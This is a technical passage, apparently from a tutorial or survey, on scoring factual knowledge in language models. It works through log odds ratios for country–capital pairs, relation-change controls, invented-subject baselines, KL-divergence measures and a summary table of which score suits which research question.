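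The test has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge. People scored 95.1%, while the best of 20 models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1%. The models averaged 85.9% on social interactions but 61.5% on spatial relations, where people scored 95.8%. The score of one small model, phi-2, ranged from 69.6% to 77.1% when only details such as names and objects changed.

Surface features still had small effects. After accounting for the area of knowledge and the type of item, Ivanova and colleagues found that models did better on items whose words were more common and worse on longer items. An increase of one standard deviation in word frequency raised the odds of a correct answer by about 7%, which is less than two percentage points of accuracy. EWoK tests whether models understand situations described in the text, not whether they have stored facts about particular subjects. The same design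 can test knowledge of capitals if the country takes the place of the context.

### Two countries and two capitals

These made-up probabilities come from four cells of the grid:

| | After Uganda | After Bhutan |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | 0.285 | 0.0002 |
| Thimphu | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The log odds ratio measures how much the country changes the model's preference between the two capitals:

$$\ln\frac{0.285}{0.0001} - \ln\frac{0.0002}{0.05} = 7.96 + 5.52 = 13.5 \text{ nats}$$

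A ratio of zero would mean that the country made no difference to the preference. To see what cancels, split each log-probability into three parts:

$$\ln p(a \mid s) = \alpha_a + \beta_s + \gamma_{s,a}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is what the answer contributes after every subject, through its frequency, its length and the way the tokeniser splits it. The term $\beta_s$ is what the subject contributes to every answer, such as a tendency to continue with a city's name. Whatever depends on the particular combination goes into $\gamma_{s,a}$. With initials for the two countries and the two capitals, the log odds ratio is

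$$(\alpha_K + \beta_U + \gamma_{U,K}) - (\alpha_T + \beta_U + \gamma_{U,T}) - (\alpha_K + \beta_B + \gamma_{B,K}) + (\alpha_T + \beta_B + \gamma_{B,T})$$

Every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\gamma_{U,K} - \gamma_{U,T} - \gamma_{B,K} + \gamma_{B,T}$$

The cancellation works even when an answer is already so probable that a bias can't raise it much further. Suppose a bias multiplies the odds of Kampala against every other continuation by ten, whatever the country. Kampala's probability after Uganda rises only from 0.285 to 0.80, because a probability can't exceed 1, while its probability after Bhutan rises almost tenfold, to 0.0020. The difference in Kampala's log probability between the two countries therefore falls from 7.3 to 6.0 nats. But Thimphu's probability after Uganda also falls, to 0.000028, which offsets that change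 and leaves the log odds ratio at 13.5.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used the same calculation to cancel a model's preference for answering "A" or "B", then repeated the test without the context that determined the right answer. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some items contained clues to their answers. In the two-by-two case, hiding the country makes the two columns identical, so the log odds ratio is always zero.

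### What remains in the ratio

The $\gamma$ terms contain the knowledge the researcher wants to measure, but also anything else that links a particular country to a particular city. A model that has learned only that Kampala is in Africa and Thimphu in Asia could get a high ratio. Replacing Bhutan with Rwanda makes the test harder. If Kampala and Kigali have probabilities of 0.285 and 0.015 after Uganda, and 0.02 and 0.30 after Rwanda, the ratio is only 5.7 nats. Reporting both results shows how much of the first ratio may come from the continent alone.

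The effect of a split can also depend on the country, in which case it doesn't cancel. If "pala" has a probability of 0.95 after "Kam" in the sentence about Uganda but 0.50 in the one about Bhutan, the second token adds 0.64 nats to the ratio.

A model's confidence affects the ratio too. When the answers are single tokens, doubling all the logits doubles the ratio to 27 nats without changing any ranking. The share of country pairs with a positive ratio is therefore a safer way to compare models than the average ratio.

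### Changing the relation

All 13.5 nats could come from the model having often read the names of each country and its capital together. To test for this, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, kept the subject and answer and changed the relation. Their score is

$$\frac{p(a \mid s, r) + c}{\text{average of } p(a \mid s, r') \text{ over wrong relations } r' + c}$$

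where $c$ is a constant that steadies the ratio when the probabilities are tiny. In one example, the model ranked "Hindu" first as the religion of the philosopher Adi Shankara. It also ranked "Hindu" first as the religion that Shankara was against, and the score was 0.98. A score below 1 counted as a failure to learn the fact. By this standard, the smaller of two T5 models failed on 51.3% of 1,000 facts and the larger on 45.0%.

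Some of these failures may be unfair, because changing the relation also changes the answer's base rate. If "against the Hindu religion" is a more common phrase than "affiliated with the Hindu religion", the score tends to be lower for every subject. Subtracting the new relation's log odds ratio from the original's removes this effect. Suppose the researcher asks for each country's second-largest city instead, and the same four cells give a log odds ratio of 12.2 nats. Then only 1.3 of the original 13.5 nats are specific to capitals.

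The 1.3 nats may understate the model's factual knowledge, since a model that has learned the capital but not the second-largest city might give the capital when prompted for either. Testing several wrong relations is therefore better than testing one. The simplest change to the relation is to add "not", as Zhang and colleagues did. The models they trained on direct statements would have done well on the two-by-two comparison but failed this one.

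KaRR, which Dong and colleagues published a year after the relation test, compares both subjects and relations. They had people rate GPT2-XL's answers to hand-written prompts about 410 facts. KaRR's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for checking whether the model's top prediction was right. But KaRR is a geometric mean, so a high subject ratio can make up for a low relation ratio. The threshold for a known fact was 22, so an answer that the subject makes 1,000 times more probable would pass with a score of 31, even with a relation ratio of 0.98. To rule out mere association, a researcher should require each ratio to be high.

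### Invented countries as a zero point

A country's name may suggest what its cities' names sound like. The researcher can estimate this effect by adding invented countries to the grid. If an invented country with a Ugandan-sounding name and another with a Bhutanese-sounding name give a log odds ratio of 2 nats for Kampala and Thimphu, the sound of the names could explain about 2 of the 13.5 nats.

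*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* pairs each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the topic. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates fictional names from the letter pairs in real names, then removes those that match real places in the GeoNames database or in web searches. It does not treat passing these checks as proof that a name is absent from the training text.

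Even a name that is absent from the training text may not give a true baseline for no knowledge. Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 confident predictions by GPT-2 XL about invented subjects that none of their filters for shortcuts could explain. Of these, 938 were about which country or region an invented town was the capital of, and the researchers suspect that the towns' names gave clues. The model also linked an invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Averaging over many invented names is therefore safer than relying on one.

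### Telling the model the fact

A low probability may also mean that the sentence is a poor prompt for the answer. To check, the researcher can state the fact first, as in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala. The capital of Uganda is", and use the new probability as a ceiling. If the probability of "Kampala" rises from 0.285 to 0.95, the original score was 1.2 nats below the ceiling. If it rises only to 0.40, the gap is 0.34 nats, and the wording probably explains much of the low score.

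Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared the model's predictions for every word in its vocabulary before and after it received the fact, using the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of word $k$ before and $Q_k$ its probability after. A value near zero means the fact changed the probabilities little, which Pezeshkpour takes as a sign that the model already knew it. Pezeshkpour also tried the change in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy stays the same if Kampala and Entebbe swap probabilities, so it can miss an important change.

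To test these scores, Pezeshkpour needed facts that a model knew to different degrees. The experiment started with facts that BERT and T5 had ranked poorly and trained the models on them with more and more words missing. One prompt was "John is married to", with "Niki" as the answer, while others kept only "Mark married to" or "Liam to". The models should then know the facts with fuller prompts better. The table shows how often each score put a pair of facts in the expected order:

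| Score | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 51.6% | 30.9% |
| Entropy | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| KL divergence | 74.5% | 67.8% |

The experiment's weakness is that it assumes missing words mean less knowledge. A model trained on "Liam to" may have learned just as well that Liam's wife is Ava, but do worse on the full sentence because the wording is unfamiliar. A score may therefore do well in the experiment by detecting familiar wording, which is one of the influences the researcher wants to remove. The low figures for ranking may be partly due to ties, since two facts can both have the right answer in first place.

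A small KL divergence can also mean that the model did not use the fact in its prompt. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much different statements in a prompt changed a model's predictions about 50 real and 50 invented subjects for each of 122 relations. In the model they examined most closely, statements had less effect on predictions about subjects that appeared more often in its training text. A small change for Uganda may therefore reflect the model's familiarity with the country in general.

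Pezeshkpour also compared stating a fact in the prompt with training the model on it. The results usually agreed, but most exceptions involved places or languages, including capitals. The ceiling is therefore least reliable for the kind of fact in this example, at least in older models such as BERT and T5. A model that copies poorly from its prompt also has a lower ceiling, so its unaided answers can look closer to complete knowledge.

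### When controls conflict

Dividing by the number of tokens distorts information gain and the log odds ratio. Both measures subtract log-probabilities of the same name, which already removes any constant effect of its length, and the division introduces a new one. Changing the country from Bhutan to Uganda raises Kampala's log-probability by 7.26 nats, and the reverse change raises Thimphu's by 6.21, which gives a log odds ratio of 13.5 nats. If Kampala has two tokens and Thimphu three, normalising reduces the total to 3.63 + 2.07 = 5.7. With the same probabilities, a tokeniser that kept both names whole would give 13.5.

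Popular wrong answers make a ranking by likelihood harder, but they can make a ranking by information gain easier. Here are three possible answers for Bhutan, again with made-up numbers:

| Answer | Probability | Base rate | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thimphu | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 6.2 |
| Delhi | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Punakha, the former capital | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 7.3 |

Likelihood ranks Delhi first, Thimphu second and Punakha third. Information gain reverses that order, with Delhi far behind Thimphu. A test with only popular wrong answers would therefore be hard to pass by likelihood and easy to pass by information gain, so it should also include rare wrong answers with strong links to the subject.

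Matching on frequency can leave only unusual facts. To separate answer frequency from joint frequency, a researcher needs capitals with common names that seldom appear with their countries. Victoria, the capital of Seychelles, is one, mainly because many people and other places share its name. Results for such capitals may not apply to a capital like Kampala. The log odds ratio reduces the need to match on answer frequency, so the researcher can keep more of the facts, but it doesn't adjust for joint frequency.

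### Choosing a score

When two models are compared, one may have been trained on a fact in the wording of the test and the other in different words, and none of these calculations fully corrects for that difference. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests this directly by training models on equivalent knowledge in different languages or different English wordings, so that any gap in their scores comes from the measurement.

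| Research question | Score | Controls it needs | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the model to write this answer? | Summed log-likelihood, with the answer's names added together | Correct spacing and word endings | Popular answers, guesses and wording |
| Which answer does it prefer? | Ranking by summed log-likelihood | Balanced answers, several paraphrases, plausible wrong answers | The model's own bias towards some answers |
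| How much does the subject contribute? | Information gain, without dividing by tokens | A well-estimated base rate | Telling names and association; less room for gain when the base rate is high |
| Does it match subjects with the right answers? | Log odds ratio | Similar contrast subjects, invented subjects | Association, and confidence if the size matters |
| Does it know this relation, or only that the names go together? | Log odds ratio for the right relation minus that for wrong ones | Several wrong relations with the same type of answer | Right answers that the model reuses for questions it can't answer |
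| Is a low score due to the prompt? | Distance from the probability after stating the fact | Several wordings, a check that the model uses the statement | Differences in copying and in how much prompts affect familiar subjects |
| Did it learn the fact during training? | Log-likelihood of the answer at successive checkpoints | Fixed wording, a wrong answer of the same type | How recently the model saw the fact, and growing association |
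| Which of two models knows more of these facts? | Share of facts with the right answer first, or of pairs with a positive log odds ratio | The same facts and paraphrases, base models only | Wording that suits one model's training text |
| Can it recognise an answer it seldom writes? | Contrastive prompts or normalised P(True) | Several prompt formats, similar wrong answers | Ability to use the instructions |
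| Which model predicts a text better? | Bits per byte | The same text and amount of context | Copying, style and grammar, so it is weak evidence about facts |
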